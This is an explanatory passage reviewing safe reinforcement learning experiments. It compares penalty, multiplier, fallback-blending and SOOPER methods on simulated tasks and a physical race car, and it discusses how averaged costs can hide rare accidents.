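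Wolf and colleagues ran both methods ten times on a small grid world and five times on SafeCartpole, using a different random seed for each run. In SafeCartpole, a cart has to swing up a pole while staying within two units of the centre. They saved the policy repeatedly and checked the last 1,000 training rounds on the grid and the last 500 on SafeCartpole.

| Share of late policies | Quadratic penalty | Primal-dual |
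|---|---|---|
| Grid world, over the limit by at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
| Grid world, over by at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| SafeCartpole, over by at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| SafeCartpole, over by at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| SafeCartpole, pole up for more than 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

Late in training, the primal-dual method's policy exceeded the limit by more than 0.01 almost half the time. The delay between a change in the multiplier and the policy's response is a more plausible cause than careless tuning or ties between policies. Wolf and colleagues had searched for good settings for this method, so careless tuning is an unlikely explanation. Ties are also unlikely to be the cause, because an objective that rewards even coverage has a single best pattern of visits at any weight.

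The quadratic penalty was also easy to set. On the grid, once β was large enough to enforce the constraint, the final coverage hardly changed over several orders of magnitude of β. Higher values slowed convergence, which took about 2,200 rounds at β = 0.005 and 10,000 at β = 100. The convergence proof covers only finite problems, so it does not apply to SafeCartpole. The method concerns the policy produced at the end of training and does not guarantee safety early in training.

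### Filters and blended actions

Cao and colleagues compared eight methods on four continuous tasks with limits on the state. The tasks were balancing a pole on a cart, regulating a patient's glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a goal, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground. Their own method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with a fallback controller's. The table gives the average return and number of violations over five seeds for five of the methods.

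| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety measure | 479; 74 violations | −155; 24 | 0.6; 2,437 | 602; 1,896 |
| Multiplier | 475; 99 | −193; 24 | 0.0; 262,756 | 18; 17,825 |
| Control barrier filter | 448; 44 | −143; 13 | 132; 877 | 13; 17,502 |
| Hard switch to the fallback | 385; 0 | −124; 0 | 18; 50 | 1,881; 0.2 |
| AutoSafe | 478; 0 | −131; 0 | 741; 0 | 2,015; 0 |

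The multiplier method caused more violations than ordinary learning on three of the four tasks. Cao and colleagues explain that such methods learn about safety from violations and need much more experience to converge. The comparison also puts the multiplier method at a disadvantage because it enforces a limit on average cost, while the table counts every breach of a limit on the state. In addition, AutoSafe and the hard switch start with a fallback controller that engineers derived from a model of the system and certified in advance, and the multiplier method has no such controller.

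The control barrier filter, which is meant to block unsafe actions, had about nine times as many violations on the four-legged robot as learning with no protection. AutoSafe's advantage in return is clearest on the quadrotor. On the four-legged robot, its return varied so much between seeds (a standard deviation of 758) that its lead of 135 over the hard switch is weak evidence that it performs better.

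A separate test examined why hard switching can hold back learning. The fallback controller steered a cart towards position 0, while the task rewarded the agent for reaching 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres. When the two aims conflicted, the hard switch intervened less and less often until about 20,000 steps, when the improvement stopped. At the same time, the network that predicted future reward became increasingly inaccurate. With blended actions, the agent kept reducing its reliance on the fallback.

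Cao and colleagues also trained a policy on a physical cart-pole at 50 steps a second. A small on-board computer ran it, and a workstation periodically sent updated parameters. In three runs, the system stayed safe while its performance improved and the fallback's share of the action fell.

For deterministic systems, Yang and colleagues report that their expanding safe zone stopped growing after a few rounds of exploration on classic control tasks. The approach therefore needs little data on small problems, but this result is weak evidence of how it would perform on machines with many joints.

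### SOOPER under changed dynamics

Wendl and colleagues tested whether an agent could start with a cautious policy from one simulator and keep learning safely in another with different physics. They used five tasks with five seeds each. Three came from the Real-World RL suite: swinging up a pole with limits on the cart's position, walking on two legs with limits on joint speed, and walking as a humanoid with limits on joint angles. The other two were a Safety Gym navigation task and a simulated version of the race car.

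The changes in physics differed between tasks. The pole task varied the pole's length by up to 0.1 and the motor's strength. The two-legged walker task varied torso length, and the humanoid task varied friction and hip strength. The race car's first simulator ignored the forces between tyre and ground, while the second included them.

They trained the prior policy on many randomly altered versions of the first simulator so that it would remain safe after the change. They raised the cost wherever those versions predicted different next states. Every method then started from the same prior policy and used the same kind of world model.

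The experiments compared SOOPER with CRPO, with a primal-dual method, and with SAILR, an earlier method for safe exploration that, like SOOPER, hands control to a backup policy when an action looks risky. Each policy's total reward and cost were averaged over a batch of 128 episodes. The methods were then compared on their highest average cost at any point in training and on their improvement in return over the prior policy at the end.

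SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the budget on all five tasks. Where another method also met the constraint, SOOPER's return was at least as high. CRPO and the primal-dual method are typical of what practitioners use to improve an existing policy. Their violations show that a safe starting policy is not enough if later updates can move away from it. The experiments did not include ActSafe, the closest earlier method with a comparable guarantee, so they do not show how much SOOPER improves on it in practice.

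Two further tests changed what the agent starts with or sees. In the first, the prior policy for PointGoal1 came from 2 million recorded steps instead of a simulator. Wendl and colleagues trained it with a method that penalises predictions the data do not support. SOOPER again stayed within the budget and earned more reward than the other methods. However, at 1,000 steps an episode, the recordings amount to 2,000 episodes, and the learner's safety results do not cover their collection.

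In the second, the agent swinging up the pole saw only the last three camera images, each 64 by 64 pixels in greyscale. A network trained under the altered physics compressed the images into a short list of numbers, and the world model learned to predict those numbers. The agent came close to the best return without exceeding the budget.

### Which parts of SOOPER matter

Wendl and colleagues tested versions of SOOPER with parts removed or changed. SOOPER normally ends an imagined episode when the prior policy would take over. Without this early ending, the agent had no sign in training that it was triggering the switch. On the pole and the race car, it continued to incur high costs and rely on the prior policy. Cao's group found the same difficulty with hard switching, and ending the episode is an alternative to blending the actions.

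The prior policy helped with learning as well as safety. In a version of PointGoal1 with the goal's radius halved from 0.3 to 0.15, agents that learned their main policy from scratch failed to solve the task within 200 episodes. An agent that began with the prior policy but used simple braking as its backup was safe and improved, though more slowly than SOOPER. Braking keeps the robot safe but leaves it far from the goal, whereas the prior policy cautiously continues toward it.

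A third change replaced SOOPER's planner with CRPO but kept the check that triggers the prior policy. The modified algorithm was still safe, which suggests that the check is mainly responsible for safety. It learned more slowly than SOOPER and reached a lower return on every task.

The theory assumes Gaussian noise added to the next state. To test a different kind of noise, Wendl and colleagues disturbed each action by a random amount of up to 0.25, on a scale from −1 to 1. The prior policies had not been trained with this noise, yet SOOPER stayed within the budget on all tasks and its return did not fall noticeably. On PointGoal2, SOOPER also reached similar final returns with each of three prior policies that differed in how cautious they were.

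On the pole task, raising the penalty λ_p, which makes the cost forecast more pessimistic where the model is uncertain, made the agent meet the constraint more consistently but reduced its returns. An intermediate exploration bonus worked best. When the bonus was too small, the agent did not discover better safe behaviour, and when it was too large, the agent wasted episodes on uncertain states that earned little reward.

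### The race car

The hardest test used the physical race car, which had to drive round three tyres to reach its goal. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car. Wendl and colleagues then let SOOPER learn from real drives and repeated the experiment with five seeds. By the end, the car earned roughly twice the reward of the prior policy, and the measured cost stayed within the budget throughout training.

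A repeat of the experiment used a prior policy trained on 25,000 steps of recordings from the real car, or roughly ten minutes of driving. The cautious policy from the simulator drove the car during those recordings. SOOPER again improved on its prior policy and met the constraint. This suggests that an engineer can use a simulator to get the first safe drives, use those drives to build a better prior policy, and only then let the machine explore.

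The car is hard to control in some respects, because it moves fast and its commands and position measurements arrive late. But it is small, it drives in a bounded arena and a collision with a tyre does little damage, so a failure of the method would have had minor consequences. The car and the cart-pole of Cao and colleagues are the two physical systems tested, and neither carried a person or worked near one.

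### From the theorem to the program

Unlike the algorithm in the theorems, which uses proven error bounds, the program that drove the car estimates its uncertainty from the spread of several neural networks' predictions. Wendl and colleagues found these estimates reliable in their experiments, but networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. If the car has never driven over a wet patch, all the networks may predict normal grip there, and the small spread would make the forecast look trustworthy.

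The experimenter also has to choose a λ_p much smaller than the one in the safety theorem. One can try several values on a simulated pole to see which ones break the constraint, but on a real machine those trials would cause the accidents that the method is meant to prevent. The engineer therefore has to choose λ_p in a simulator and hope that it also works on the real machine.

The safety theorem limits the expected discounted cost, but the experiments report undiscounted total costs over episodes of limited length. If costs are never negative, the undiscounted total is at least as large as the discounted total over the same steps, so keeping it within the same budget is a stricter test for those steps.

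The prior policy must be safe under every plausible model. In the simulated tasks, the experimenters choose both the range of training conditions and the change made after training, so they can make the range wide enough to cover that change. They don't control how a real car differs from its simulator, so the hardware result is stronger evidence than another simulated task would be.

Despite these differences, the check against the budget, the cautious forecast and the switch to a known policy all come from the theory, and tests that remove these parts show that they matter. A successful experiment supports the program's design but does not confirm that the theorem's conditions held. The theorem also gives no failure probability for a program that uses error bounds other than its own.

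### What averages can hide

A batch of 128 episodes gives a good estimate of the average cost when costs are similar from one episode to the next, but it is much less informative about rare accidents. Suppose a policy has a 2 per cent chance of an accident that costs 100 and no other costs. Its expected cost is 2, twice a budget of 1. Yet 27 per cent of the time, a batch of 128 episodes has at most one accident, and the measured average is then below 0.8. Even if a batch has no accidents, the accident rate could still be as high as one in 43 episodes at the 95 per cent confidence level.

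For the simulated tasks, Wendl and colleagues take the highest average cost over the whole of training. This is a severe test in one respect, because a learner whose true cost was exactly on budget would exceed the budget in about half of its batches by chance. SOOPER must therefore have kept some distance from the limit. The test is weaker for accidents that are too rare to appear in most batches.

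Averaging over seeds can also hide failures. If the budget is 25, and four training runs have a cost of 20 and a fifth has a cost of 40, the average is 24 even though one run in five is far over budget. A guarantee "with probability 1 − δ" is about separate training runs, so the relevant evidence is how many runs stayed within the budget from start to finish. If five out of five runs did, the failure rate could still be as high as 45 per cent, and if three out of three did, it could be as high as 63 per cent. Supporting a claim of δ = 0.01 by experiment alone would take about 300 runs, all within the budget.

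A simulator can supply such numbers, at least for the accidents it models, but they are much harder to get on hardware. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the race car crashes in fewer than one episode in 10,000, an engineer would need about 30,000 drives without a crash. At ten seconds each, that is 83 hours of driving with a single fixed policy, not counting the time to return the car to the start. A learner changes its policy between episodes, so most drives in a training run are evidence about policies it no longer uses.
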